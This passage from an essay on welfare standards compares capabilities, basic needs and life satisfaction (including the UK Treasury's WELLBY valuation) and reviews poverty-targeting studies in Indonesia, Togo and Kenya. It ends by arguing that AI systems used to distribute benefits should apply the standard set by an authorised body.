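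Neither work built or tested a system, so there is no evidence yet of how a capability standard would perform in an agency. Ratti and Graves suggest a more modest use, examining the conversion factors assumed in a tool's design. A bicycle expands what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not in a desert. A Medicaid chatbot likewise helps only people who have a device and can read its answers and act on them. Auditors could check these conditions without measuring anyone's full set of capabilities.

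### The charge of paternalism

Both standards allow someone other than the claimant to say what a decent life requires, which invites the charge of paternalism. The charge is most serious for needs, because if people can need what they do not want, an official can override their wishes and claim to be helping them. Gough concedes that expert knowledge about needs is "inherently elitist". He answers that experts must combine it with the experience of the people concerned, who know which food, housing or care would work for them. But he allows compromise only over how to meet needs, not over the general character of the needs themselves, so a person who rejects the account of health or autonomy has no say in it.

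Capability theorists reply that their standard protects choice. Nussbaum distinguishes between pushing people into functionings that others consider valuable and leaving the choice to them. A government that guarantees the capability to be well nourished has to make food available, but it should not force anyone to break a fast. London and Heidari make the same point about work. Someone who works long hours out of love for the job has a different claim on society from someone who cannot afford to rest, even though both may fall below a threshold for leisure.

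This reply is strong but incomplete, and some capability theorists do not want it to be complete. In *Capabilitarianism*, Robeyns (2016) notes that all capability theorists focus on functionings for infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. She argues that some of the same reasons extend to other adults, who often make impulsive choices that harm them. A generous welfare state may also ask people to do something in return, such as learn to read or acquire skills for work. A capability theory can therefore include some paternalism without contradiction.

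SNAP benefits can be spent only on food, but recipients have traditionally had a wide choice within that limit. Since 2025 several states have obtained federal permission to stop recipients from buying soft drinks with their benefits. The restriction removes an option in order to promote a functioning, a healthier diet. Whether it is justified depends partly on whether it improves diets. Even if it does, recipients can object that other shoppers keep the choice.

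London and Heidari set four conditions under which overriding a competent adult is justified. The person intervening must know what the adult would choose on reflection, the adult must be unaware of some relevant fact, there must be no way to tell them in time, and the intervention must not impose burdens greater than the risk it averts. For example, pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train can meet all four conditions.

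Suppose a model predicts that a tenant will fall behind with the rent, and a benefits office automatically starts paying her landlord directly without asking her. The prediction may be accurate, but the office doesn't know what she would have chosen, and it had time to write to her first.

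## Subjective wellbeing as a standard

An official who applies a list of needs or capabilities can still overrule the people the list is meant to serve. A standard of subjective wellbeing leaves less room for this because people's own answers are the evidence of how well their lives are going, though what those answers mean depends on the question asked.

### Satisfaction, feeling and preference

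The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a large sample of adults four questions about their wellbeing: how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, how worthwhile they find the things they do, how happy they felt yesterday, and how anxious they felt yesterday. They answer each on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

Life satisfaction is a judgement on a whole life, whereas yesterday's happiness is a momentary feeling. Researchers also have finer measures of feeling, such as the U-index, which *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes as the proportion of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. A nurse who works nights on a cancer ward might feel tired and anxious for much of the week and still rate her life at 9. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* says that income predicts life satisfaction but not the emotional side of wellbeing. That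 is probably too strong, because Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023) that most people's everyday happiness rises with income.

*Determinants of Well-Being* calls preference satisfaction the standard view of wellbeing in welfare economics. On this view, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, which need not involve any feeling. Derek Parfit gave a counterexample in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You meet a gravely ill stranger and strongly want him to recover. Years later he does, but you have forgotten him and never find out. Your preference has been satisfied, yet it is hard to believe that your life has improved, and no survey of your mood or satisfaction would show a change.

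Economists often measure preferences by what people pay, or say they would pay. This gives more influence to people with more money, since a rich man can offer more for a park than a poor man who wants it just as much.

### The WELLBY and its price

Life satisfaction has become the usual measure of wellbeing in public policy, partly because it gives analysts a single number to add up. Their unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. A course that raises someone's score by 0.2 points for two years produces 0.4 WELLBYs.

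HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021). The guidance supplements the Green Book, the rules that government departments follow when they compare the costs and benefits of spending proposals.

The lower figure is based on the government's value for a year of life in full health, £70,158. People with no health problems typically rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is no better than being dead. A healthy year is therefore worth seven points, and dividing £70,158 by 7 gives £10,023. The higher figure comes from research on how much satisfaction rises with income. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by the estimated effect, 1.96, gives £15,649. The Treasury rounded both figures and took the midpoint.

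The assumption about death is important, although it appears in a technical annex. Frijters and Krekel (2022) estimate that people are indifferent between living and not living at a score of around 2. With that figure, a healthy year is worth only six points, which raises the lower estimate to £11,693 per WELLBY and makes extending lives less valuable relative to improving them. The evidence is thin either way, because the main British survey was small and its respondents found very low scores hard to imagine.

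The £13,000 is still the official central value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), updated in February, refers readers to the supplementary guidance for the latest figure. When an MP asked in June whether the Chancellor planned to update that guidance, she cited the 2021 text and announced no revision, as Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records. Analysts do have to convert the value to current prices:

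V = £13,000 × (P / P₂₀₁₉) × (G / G₂₀₁₉)^1.3

where P is the price level and G is national income per head. If prices have risen by 25 per cent since 2019 and income per head has not changed, a WELLBY is worth £16,250. The consultancy behind State of Life's *Social impact made simpler* (2024) put the figure at £15,300 two years ago.

The Treasury values a WELLBY the same whoever receives it, on grounds of equity, so an extra point of life satisfaction counts no more for someone miserable than for anyone else. It does give extra weight to money that goes to poorer people. In a worked example about a youth programme, it multiplies a young person's £10,456 gain in income from finding a job by 2.4, because that person is in the poorest fifth of the population. It values the accompanying 0.46-point rise in life satisfaction at the ordinary rate, which comes to £5,980.

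### When the total and the threshold disagree

Suppose a council can afford only one of two year-long programmes. The first would raise 100 people from 4 to 5, yielding 100 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 million at the 2019 value. The second would raise 50 people from 7 to 9.1, yielding 105 WELLBYs, worth £1.365 million. An AI system told to maximise WELLBYs would recommend the second.

A threshold of 5 changes the answer in favour of the first programme, which brings 100 people up to that score, while everybody in the second was already well above it. It is a natural threshold because the ONS classes scores from 0 to 4 as low. Even without a threshold, the first programme comes out ahead if a point for someone at 4 counts for just over 5 per cent more than a point for someone at 7 or above.

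The comparison also assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged this assumption in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). They argued that survey answers show only who is happier, not by how much, and that stretching one part of the scale can reverse conclusions about which group is happier on average. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald responded to such doubts in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022) by showing that the less satisfied people say they are with a job, a home or a marriage, the more likely they are to leave it, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. This is good evidence that the steps are roughly equal, but it is not precise enough to decide between programmes that differ by 5 per cent.

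### The subjective poverty line

Survey answers can also set an income threshold. In *The Poverty Line: Concept and Measurement* (1977), Theo Goedhart, Victor Halberstadt, Arie Kapteyn and Bernard van Praag proposed asking people what income they would need to just make ends meet. Richer people name higher minimums, so no single answer can serve as the line. But the minimum rises more slowly than income, and the method sets the line where the two are equal. People below it typically say they need more than they have, and people above it say they could manage on less.

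For a single person, the relationship is

ln(minimum) = a + c × ln(income)

At the line, the minimum and the income are the same amount, z. Substituting z for both gives ln(z) = a + c × ln(z), so that

z = exp(a / (1 − c))

With a = 4 and c = 0.4, the line is exp(6.67), or about 786. If incomes are in pounds a month, someone on £400 would typically name a minimum of £600, and someone on £1,500 would name £1,018. The value of c measures how strongly the minimum people name depends on their own income. At 0.4, a person with 10 per cent more income names a minimum about 4 per cent higher.

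The method lets the public as a whole set the poverty line, rather than experts or each individual. A woman on £700 a month who says £600 is plenty still counts as poor, because the line depends on the general pattern of answers. This partly protects people who have learned to expect little, whose own low figures would otherwise count against them.

### The case for letting people judge

The main argument for subjective wellbeing is that people are entitled to judge their own lives. A monk and a banker can both rate their lives 8 out of 10 for different reasons, and nobody has to decide which of them is right about what matters. This is an advantage over any list of what makes a life good when a government or an AI system serves people who disagree about that.

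The standard can also reveal losses that other measures miss. Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than people in work, even after researchers allow for their lower income, so replacing a lost wage does not make up for everything else lost with the job. The method also does not require people to predict their own feelings, which they often do badly. In one study that HM Treasury uses as an example, researchers compared the life satisfaction of a water company's customers who had and had not experienced flooding. At the WELLBY value, sewage flooding inside a home cost £145,220 per property. A survey about hypothetical flooding implied £101,500. Part of the gap may arise because the survey asked about reducing the risk of a flood, rather than about a flood that had certainly happened.

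These advantages are greatest when analysts estimate how a programme changes people's scores, and weaker when an agency compares individual claimants. According to HM Treasury, fixed traits, presumably genetic, account for a third to a half of the differences in people's wellbeing. An agency that ranked claimants by their scores would therefore favour a gloomy person over a cheerful one in identical circumstances. Claimants who knew that money depended on their scores would also have a reason to report lower ones.

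An AI system could avoid the second problem by predicting each claimant's satisfaction from records instead of asking them. But it would then be judging people's lives for them, and the main argument for the standard would no longer apply.

### Adaptation to hardship

Amartya Sen's observation that people can be cheerful despite severe deprivation grew into the best-known objection to subjective standards. He developed it in works such as *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) and *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), and its steps are roughly these:

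1. A standard of satisfaction gives people a weaker claim to help the more satisfied they are.
2. People who live with lasting deprivation often reduce their hopes to what seems possible, because constant disappointment is hard to bear.
3. They may then report fairly high satisfaction although they are still hungry, ill or under someone else's control.
4. Hunger, illness and subjection give people a claim on others whether or not they have come to accept them.
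5. A standard of satisfaction therefore underrates the claims of people who have adapted.

Sen supported the psychological part with health figures from two Indian states in *Health: Perception versus Observation* (2002). People in Kerala lived much longer than people in Bihar but reported far more illness, probably because better schooling and medical care had taught them to recognise it. The figures show how deprivation can lower the standard by which people judge their condition, though they measure reported illness rather than life satisfaction.

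Studies find that people adapt somewhat to disability, but less than is often claimed. In Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman's *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), the 29 participants paralysed in accidents rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5, against 3.82 for a comparison group, though the paper is often cited as proof that people get used to anything. Richard Lucas's *Long-Term Disability Is Associated with Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007) used better data, following 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their satisfaction fell sharply and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee's *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008) also used British data and found more recovery, about 30 per cent of the initial fall for severe disabilities and 50 per cent for moderate ones.

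The evidence of adaptation to poverty is weaker still. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), by Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi, analysed data on almost 54,000 people in Germany. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and stayed low for as long as they remained poor. HM Treasury draws a similar conclusion about unemployment, and adds that people adapt little to things that regularly draw their attention, which presumably include unpaid bills.

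Wellbeing researchers can therefore reply that their measure does register hardship. The German study cannot fully answer Sen, however, because its participants could remember being better off. A labourer born into bondage has no score from before the hardship for comparison. International surveys help a little. Angus Deaton found in *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World* (2008) that people in poor countries rate their lives much lower on average than people in rich ones, which would be surprising if lifelong poverty led to complete adaptation. But Sen's argument needs only partial adaptation. If a disability lowers someone's score from 8 to 6 and the score later recovers to 7, a WELLBY calculation then counts only half the original loss, although the person's taxi fares are as high as ever.

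Another reply is that adaptation can be a real improvement. Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that others are too quick to dismiss such testimony as a sign of low expectations. Her argument is a convincing warning against pitying people who do not need it, but it does not show that a satisfied person has no claim. A person's score is evidence about how their life is going, and what others owe them is a separate question. Ben may rate his life at 8 and still be right to object that he pays £30 a week for journeys and heating that Ann does not need.

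### The man who would build a monument

In *Preference and urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls a standard subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. If the strength of a claim depended on how much the person wanted something, strangers would have at least as much reason to help him with the monument as with food. Scanlon thinks this is plainly wrong. In his view, the urgency of a claim depends on what the interest is, not only on how important it is to the person who has it.

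Scanlon's example is about what the man can ask of others, and it does not imply that he is mistaken about his own life. He may be right to value the monument above his health, and nobody is stopping him from building it. The charge of paternalism is therefore weaker than it first appears.

Explaining why food should have priority is harder. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular. If we say food matters more because hunger is a more serious harm, we already assume an objective ranking of harms. A defender of preferences can also ask why strangers who want to help the man for his own sake should discount what he cares about most.

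Researchers who favour life satisfaction reply instead that their standard does not measure how strongly people want things. If going without food would leave the man ill and miserable, his ratings will fall, and a WELLBY calculation will favour the food. This answers the objection when he has misjudged what will satisfy him. But if the monument really would raise his score by two points and a decent diet by only one, the calculation would favour the monument, and Scanlon's objection would apply to life satisfaction as much as to preferences.

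Some writers have used the example to argue for giving people goods instead of cash. Bruenig (2013) rejects this use in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*. An objective standard for how much people receive is compatible with complete freedom in how they use it. A government can decide that hunger justifies a payment of £50 and the wish for a monument justifies nothing, then pay the £50 in cash and let the man spend it on stone.

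### What people want besides happiness

Whether people regard satisfaction as what matters is partly an empirical question. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012; final version 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics, and tested how much weight Americans give to each. Their main analysis covers 4,608 online survey respondents.

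Each respondent chose between pairs of imaginary options. One option might offer somewhat better health over the next four years and the other somewhat more freedom, with everything else equal. Some choices concerned the respondent's own life, while others were votes on national policy. Because a computer picked the aspects at random, the researchers could estimate how strongly each one influenced people's choices. These are some of the results for personal choices, with the aspects ranked from 1 to 108:

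| Aspect | Rank |
|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of you and your family | 1 |
| Your health | 3 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 4 |
| Your financial security | 6 |
| Having options in life and the freedom to choose among them | 9 |
| Life satisfaction | 11 |
| Feeling that what you do is worthwhile | 20 |
| How happy you feel | 39 |
| Not feeling anxious | 92 |

Life satisfaction ranked high, and much higher than momentary feeling, but below several things a person could have without being satisfied, such as a good character. In the policy votes, freedom from corruption, injustice and the abuse of power had the greatest weight, and help for people who struggle also ranked high. Benjamin and colleagues interpret these results as support for Sen's emphasis on capabilities.

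A natural reply is that people already take health, family and freedom into account when they rate their lives. *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level* gives this as a reason for the measure's appeal, and Frijters and Krekel maintain that the WELLBY captures almost everything important to people. But if so, respondents should have ranked life satisfaction above the things it includes. They may not have done so because the instructions told them to treat everything unlisted as equal, which could have led them to read "satisfaction" narrowly. The researchers reran the analysis without life satisfaction and similar overall judgements, and got almost the same weights for the other aspects. That makes the rest of the ranking more credible, but it doesn't show how respondents understood "satisfaction".

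Hypothetical choices have weaknesses too. Benjamin and colleagues call their central assumption, that stated preferences are an unbiased guide to true ones, "surely wrong". For instance, social status and power over others ranked at the very bottom, although other research suggests that people care a great deal about their relative position. Respondents may have reported the preferences they would like to have. Wellbeing researchers can add that people often mispredict what will satisfy them. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict satisfaction, but it doesn't apply if people value honesty or freedom for reasons other than satisfaction.

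Respondents with incomes above $50,000 a year ranked life satisfaction 5th, while those below that level ranked it 41st. Its weight relative to the average aspect was 70 per cent as large in the poorer group as in the richer one. The sample was not representative, so the gap may not hold for the whole population. If it does, an AI system that used life satisfaction as its only standard would judge poorer people's lives by something that matters less to them than to the better off.

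## How the choice of standard changes who is helped

If income, needs, capabilities and life satisfaction all identified the same people, a benefits office could use whichever was cheapest to measure. Many governments in effect assume this overlap when they treat low income or low spending as a sign of every other kind of deprivation.

### How far measures of poverty overlap

Ruggeri Laderchi, Saith and Stewart (2003) tested that assumption in *Does it matter that we don't agree on the definition of poverty?*, using national surveys from India and Peru. People counted as poor in money if they fell below the national poverty line. Adults counted as poor in education if they were illiterate and poor in health if they reported a chronic illness. Children counted as poor in education if they were out of school and poor in health if they were undernourished. The education and health criteria measure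 functionings, as the Multidimensional Poverty Index does, although the study calls them capabilities.

| | India, children | India, adults | Peru, children | Peru, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor in education, share not poor in money | 43% | 60% | 32% | 37% |
| Poor in health or nutrition, share not poor in money | 53% | 63% | 21% | 55% |
| Poor in money, share not poor in education | 65% | 38% | 93% | 73% |
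| Poor in money, share not poor in health or nutrition | 53% | 91% | 66% | 94% |

Some of the largest figures are large partly because the two standards count very different numbers of people as deprived. In Peru, 54 per cent of people were poor in money, but only 7 per cent of children were out of school. Even if every child out of school came from a poor family, about 87 per cent of poor children would still be in school. The figures for chronic illness are also weak evidence because they rely on people's own reports, as in Sen's comparison of Kerala and Bihar.

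In India, 62 per cent of adults below the income poverty line were illiterate, compared with 52 per cent of all adults, so low income is a fairly weak guide to whether someone can read. Moving the line would not identify illiterate adults much better, since a third of adults in the richest tenth of the population were also illiterate.

People's own views of whether they are poor also differ from the official measure. In rural Peru, 42 per cent of people below the monetary poverty line did not consider themselves poor, and 29 per cent of those who considered themselves poor were above the line. Adaptation to hardship might explain the first figure but not the second.

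Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle later found a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa in *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children Are Not Found in Poor Households* (2019). About three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households. If undernutrition were unrelated to household wealth, the figure would be four-fifths.

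### Neighbours against a formula in Indonesia

Measures of poverty can disagree because of mistakes as well as because they reflect different ideas of poverty. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages that helps to separate the two explanations. The government had a practical reason to take part. An earlier national cash programme had missed 47 per cent of the poor, by the World Bank's estimate, and more than 2,000 village officials had refused to work on it because of anger about who was on the list.

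The researchers chose one neighbourhood of about 54 households on average in each village and set how many households would receive a one-time payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3. They then randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods of choosing the recipients.

In 209 neighbourhoods, the government used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from things an official can easily see. Surveyors recorded 49 indicators, such as the type of roof, ownership of a motorbike and the education of the head of the household. The weights for these indicators came from earlier surveys, and the formula explained a little under half of the variation in consumption.

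In 214 other neighbourhoods, residents met and ranked every household. A facilitator hung a string across the room to represent the range from poorest to best off. He held up two cards with the names of households, asked which was better off, and pinned them to the string. He then placed the remaining cards one at a time. In the other 217 neighbourhoods, residents ranked the households and the government then applied its formula to those at the bottom.

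The researchers judged the results against household consumption, which they had already measured in a separate survey. They counted an error when a household living on less than about $2 a day per person (adjusted for local prices) received nothing, or when a household above that line received the payment. In the table, the figures for neighbours and the mix are the average under the formula plus each method's estimated effect.

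| Result | Formula | Neighbours | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, judged by consumption | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Correlation with consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with residents' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

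The formula was slightly better at finding people with low consumption, though it missed 52 per cent of them. The neighbours' extra errors mostly involved households close to the poverty line, and the neighbours identified the very poorest at least as well as the formula did. When Alatas and colleagues simulated a monthly payment of 200,000 rupiah, the formula left fewer people below the $2 line, but the neighbours' choices reduced the squared shortfall more, a measure that gives extra weight to the deepest poverty. Both differences were small and not statistically significant.

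Residents clearly preferred to do the ranking themselves, but this does not prove that their idea of poverty was better. They were just as satisfied where only a few local leaders had attended the meeting, and their satisfaction did not depend on how closely the list matched the formula. They may simply have liked that the decision was made locally.

### Why the neighbours disagreed

To test whether powerful families steered the money to their relatives, the researchers restricted half of the meetings to at most seven people, chosen by the neighbourhood head. This did not change the error rate. Leaders and their relatives were also about seven percentage points less likely to receive the payment when neighbours chose the recipients than when the formula did.

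Tiredness explains a little more. The meetings lasted about an hour and 40 minutes, and households were ranked in random order. In the neighbourhoods that relied on residents alone, the error rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for the first household than for the last, although the estimate is imprecise. Early in the meetings, residents did slightly better than the formula even by the government's own measure.

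They also knew things about one another's spending that the formula missed. Their private rankings predicted a household's consumption even after the researchers controlled for everything in the formula.

The remaining explanation is that residents meant something other than low consumption by poverty. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked widows about ten percentile points poorer than others, and families with connections to local leaders about nine points richer. Both adjustments make sense if poverty includes exposure to future misfortune, since a widow has fewer ways to earn and a well-connected family has someone to turn to. Residents also ranked large households as better off than small ones with the same consumption per person, presumably because people who live together can share a kitchen and a roof. They ranked families who spent heavily on tobacco and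 alcohol as poorer, rather than penalising them.

Residents may make some of these adjustments to estimate consumption, rather than because they hold a different standard. Surveys measure consumption imperfectly, and a neighbour who cannot see a family's spending may infer it from the father's schooling, as Alatas and colleagues acknowledge. That explanation is less plausible for household size, where residents seem to reject simply dividing consumption by the number of people. The neighbours' rankings also matched households' ratings of themselves better than the formula did. The researchers collected those ratings before anyone had heard of the payments, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

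The experiment is therefore good evidence that about three points of "error" came largely from a disagreement over what to measure. Residents seem to have used a standard closer to capabilities than to consumption, because they considered what a household could earn and how well it could cope with a shock. Alatas and colleagues conclude that the small loss of accuracy does not clearly justify overruling the villagers.

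### What Togo's phone model learned to predict

The Indonesian formula was a simple prediction model with a standard built into it. Togo's government used a much more complex one in 2020 for Novissi, its COVID-19 emergency cash programme. Novissi first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé. When the programme expanded to the country's 100 poorest cantons (the smallest administrative units), the government had enough money for only 29 per cent of the people who registered, and it had no database that showed who was poor.

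Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe a system they helped build to estimate poverty from phone records in Togo. The country's two mobile operators supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. The researchers used these to calculate several hundred features for each subscriber, such as how many people they called, how far they travelled and how much they used their phones at night. They also surveyed 8,915 subscribers to estimate how poor each one was, and trained an algorithm to predict those estimates from the features. The resulting model could estimate the poverty of millions of people they had not surveyed.

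The survey supplied the measure that the model was trained to predict, and this measure was the model's standard. The researchers would have preferred to use consumption, but measuring it had required interviews of about three hours, with questions on more than 200 items, and the phone survey took only 40 minutes. They instead used a proxy means test with 12 questions about assets and family circumstances, which explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption nationally. A version designed for rural areas explained only 17 per cent of the variation there. The phone model was therefore predicting a formula's estimate of consumption, which was itself a proxy for poverty.

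By this measure the model did better than the alternatives available to the government. It missed 53 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent, while the other methods missed between 59 and 78 per cent and a lottery would have missed about 70. Its area under the curve (AUC), a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for paying everyone in the poorest areas. In a simulated national programme, where the researchers could compare the results with actual consumption, a phone model scored 0.73 and missed 50 per cent of the poorest. An up-to-date proxy means test would have scored 0.85, but Togo did not have the data to run one.

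### Why accuracy cannot choose the target

Researchers in this field call the outcome a model learns to predict the "ground truth". According to *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, most such work trains a model to predict a survey measure of wealth from satellite or phone data. The term "ground truth" is misleading if it suggests that the survey measure is the truth about who is poor. Accuracy means agreement with that measure, so a model can be highly accurate even if the measure is the wrong one to use.

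In Togo, the researchers also built a wealth index from the assets people reported in the phone survey, and its correlation with the proxy means test was only 0.10. The poorest 29 per cent by assets included just 30 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent by the proxy means test, about what random selection would achieve. The index was crude, since it depended mostly on whether people had a toilet, a radio and a motorcycle. But an agency in a hurry might well have trained its model on it, and would then have paid largely different people from those the proxy means test would select.

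The other result is that Novissi's original rule of paying informal workers would have missed 78 per cent of the poorest in the rural cantons, which is worse than a lottery. However, the government had chosen informal workers because the lockdown had stopped them from working. It was trying to replace lost earnings, and the share of the poorest who were missed does not measure how well the rule did that. Aiken and colleagues suggest that a future model could identify the people whose consumption had fallen the most. It could use the same phone records, but it might rank a trader who had lost most of a good income ahead of a farmer who had always been poor.

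The Indian figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose an agency there had a model that identified adults below the money line without error. If the agency's real aim was to reach adults who could not read, it would still miss 60 per cent of them. A better algorithm could not reduce that figure, because the model would already be doing what the agency had asked.

Fairness checks also depend on the target. In Togo, the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but errors were judged against household consumption, which does not show how a family shares its money. The check also covered only households with an active phone number. In rural areas 71 per cent of men owned a phone, compared with 33 per cent of women.

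Accuracy still matters, because a model that predicts capabilities very badly might reach fewer people with poor capabilities than one that predicts consumption well. An agency has to consider both how closely a target matches its aim and how well a model can predict that target, and an accuracy score measures only the second.

### Those who have least and those who gain most

All the methods so far look for people who are badly off. An agency could instead look for the people whom a payment would help most. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, express the choice as a problem of maximising

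Σ W(Yᵢ + Tᵢ × Δᵢ)

where Yᵢ is what household i would have without the payment, Δᵢ is how much the payment would add, and Tᵢ is 1 if the household receives it and 0 if not. The function W gives the value of each level, and it normally rises more slowly as a household becomes richer.

Suppose one household has 50 and would gain 10, while another has 80 and would gain 20, perhaps because it could invest the money in a shop. If W is the logarithm, paying the poorer household adds 0.18 to W and paying the richer one adds 0.22, so the richer household comes first. If W is −1/Y, which gives more weight to the worst off, the poorer household comes first.

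To see whether such cases are common, the researchers studied 4,749 households in rural Kenya that were eligible for a charity's cash transfers. They used machine learning to predict, from the same basic facts about each household, how poor it would be without the money and how much it would gain from it. They then compared the half predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most, two groups that partly overlap. Consumption per person was 45 per cent lower in the most deprived half, but the transfers raised consumption 64 per cent more in the half predicted to gain most.

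Those figures come from the 2022 working paper. In the final article, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing recipients only by deprivation is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". This result matters for agencies that have spent years trying to find the poorest more accurately.

The fact that some households gain more from money does not mean agencies should pay those that gain most. In Kenya, households headed by middle-aged people tended to gain more, while those headed by young or old people tended to be more deprived, so a rule based on gains would move money away from many elderly people. Such a rule can give people less because a disadvantage limits what they gain from money, as in Sen's example of an official who maximises total utility. A sufficientarian who gives priority to people below the threshold could accept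 all the Kenyan study's results and still pay the poorest first.

Which households gain most also depends on the outcome measured. On an index of food security, the more deprived households gained more. Haushofer and colleagues suspect that this is because the index reflects food per person, which favours small households when every household receives the same sum. When they looked at total spending on food, they again found the usual trade-off between helping the most deprived and helping those who benefit most. They studied one programme in one place, and note that the results might differ if they had measured capabilities. They suggest that governments could give cash to those who benefit most from it while removing the barriers that hold back the most deprived.

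### Four households and four standards

The people in the table below are invented, and each lives alone. Mira has retired early, owns a sound house and lives mostly on her savings. Owen lives in a damp cottage, eats badly and ignores a treatable illness, but he has turned down a dry flat, free meals and a clinic appointment. Ruth uses a wheelchair. Her relatives keep her well fed and housed, but she depends on them for money, can seldom leave home and cannot find an employer who will hire her. Sam's wife died in the spring.

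| Person | Weekly income | Basic needs unmet, out of 11 | Capabilities out of reach, out of 10 | Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Standard that puts this person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | £90 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Income |
| Owen | £140 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Basic needs |
| Ruth | £190 | 1 | 3 | 8 | Capabilities |
| Sam | £240 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Life satisfaction |

In real populations, the standards separate people less neatly than they do here, because people who do badly on one standard are usually somewhat more likely to do badly on the others. Counting items also treats each need or capability as equally important, which an agency might reject.

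Ruggeri Laderchi and colleagues recommend combining methods to identify the poor, but this requires a rule for how many shortfalls qualify someone for help. Suppose a shortfall is an income below £120, any unmet need, any capability out of reach, or a life satisfaction score of 4 or less. If one shortfall is enough, all four people qualify. If the rule requires two, only Ruth qualifies, and if it requires all four shortfalls, nobody does.

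## Who has the authority to set the standard

An agency has to choose a standard before it can decide whether Mira, Owen, Ruth or Sam comes first. If it uses an AI system, the system's designers could choose the standard, or they could build the system for deference. Deference means that the system applies and names the authorised standard instead of substituting its own. The authorised standard is the one set by a body entitled to set it for that decision.

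### What deference requires

A system defers if it meets these conditions:

- It recommends what the authorised standard implies, given the facts of the case.
- It tells the user which standard it applied and who set it.
- If the standard leaves something open, such as how to compare two shortfalls, it points out the gap and does not fill it silently.

One way to test for deference is to change one thing at a time. The recommendations should change if Parliament raises the income limit, but not if a caseworker with different politics takes over the file or the developer's retraining shifts the model's leanings.

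Take Ann, who has £95 a week, and Ben, who has £110 but spends £30 of it on the extra costs of disability. Suppose the statute ranks claimants by income and allows no deductions. The table compares deference with three things that people often confuse with it.

| Approach | What the system does | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Ranks by income and cites the statute | Ann |
| Neutrality | Gives the ranking under each standard and recommends none | Nobody |
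| Agreeing with the user | Adopts the caseworker's view that disability costs should count | Ben |
| Averaging opinions | Deducts £18 from Ben's income, because 60 per cent of people in a survey would deduct the full £30 and the rest nothing | Ben, at £92 |

A neutral AI is useful to a policy adviser who asks whether the law should recognise disability costs, but not to a caseworker who has to pay either Ann or Ben today. If the AI agrees with its user, the payment depends on who opens the file. Averaging people's views produces, in this case, a rule that nobody in the survey supports and no legislature has passed, even though it looks more democratic.

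A system can defer to the statute without endorsing it. After putting Ann first, as the statute requires, it can add that Ben would come first if the law deducted his costs. Deferring to the statute is also different from obeying whoever runs the office, because a manager who tells the system to ignore the statute has no more authority over the standard than the caseworker does.

### The argument for deference

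1. Reasonable people disagree about what a decent life requires.
2. A public distribution binds people who reject the standard behind it.
3. Imposing a contested standard on people requires authority.
4. Neither an AI model nor its developer has that authority.
5. An AI system that helps to distribute benefits should therefore apply a standard set by a body that does.

John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that even people who reason well keep disagreeing because the evidence is complicated and their experiences lead them to weigh it differently. People hardly disagree about the worst cases, since almost everyone accepts that people need food and essential medicine. But a benefits office needs a specific amount and a list of what counts as a need, and people usually stop agreeing before they reach that level of detail. People who all regard hunger as a national crisis can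 still disagree about whether someone with £60 a week should get help.

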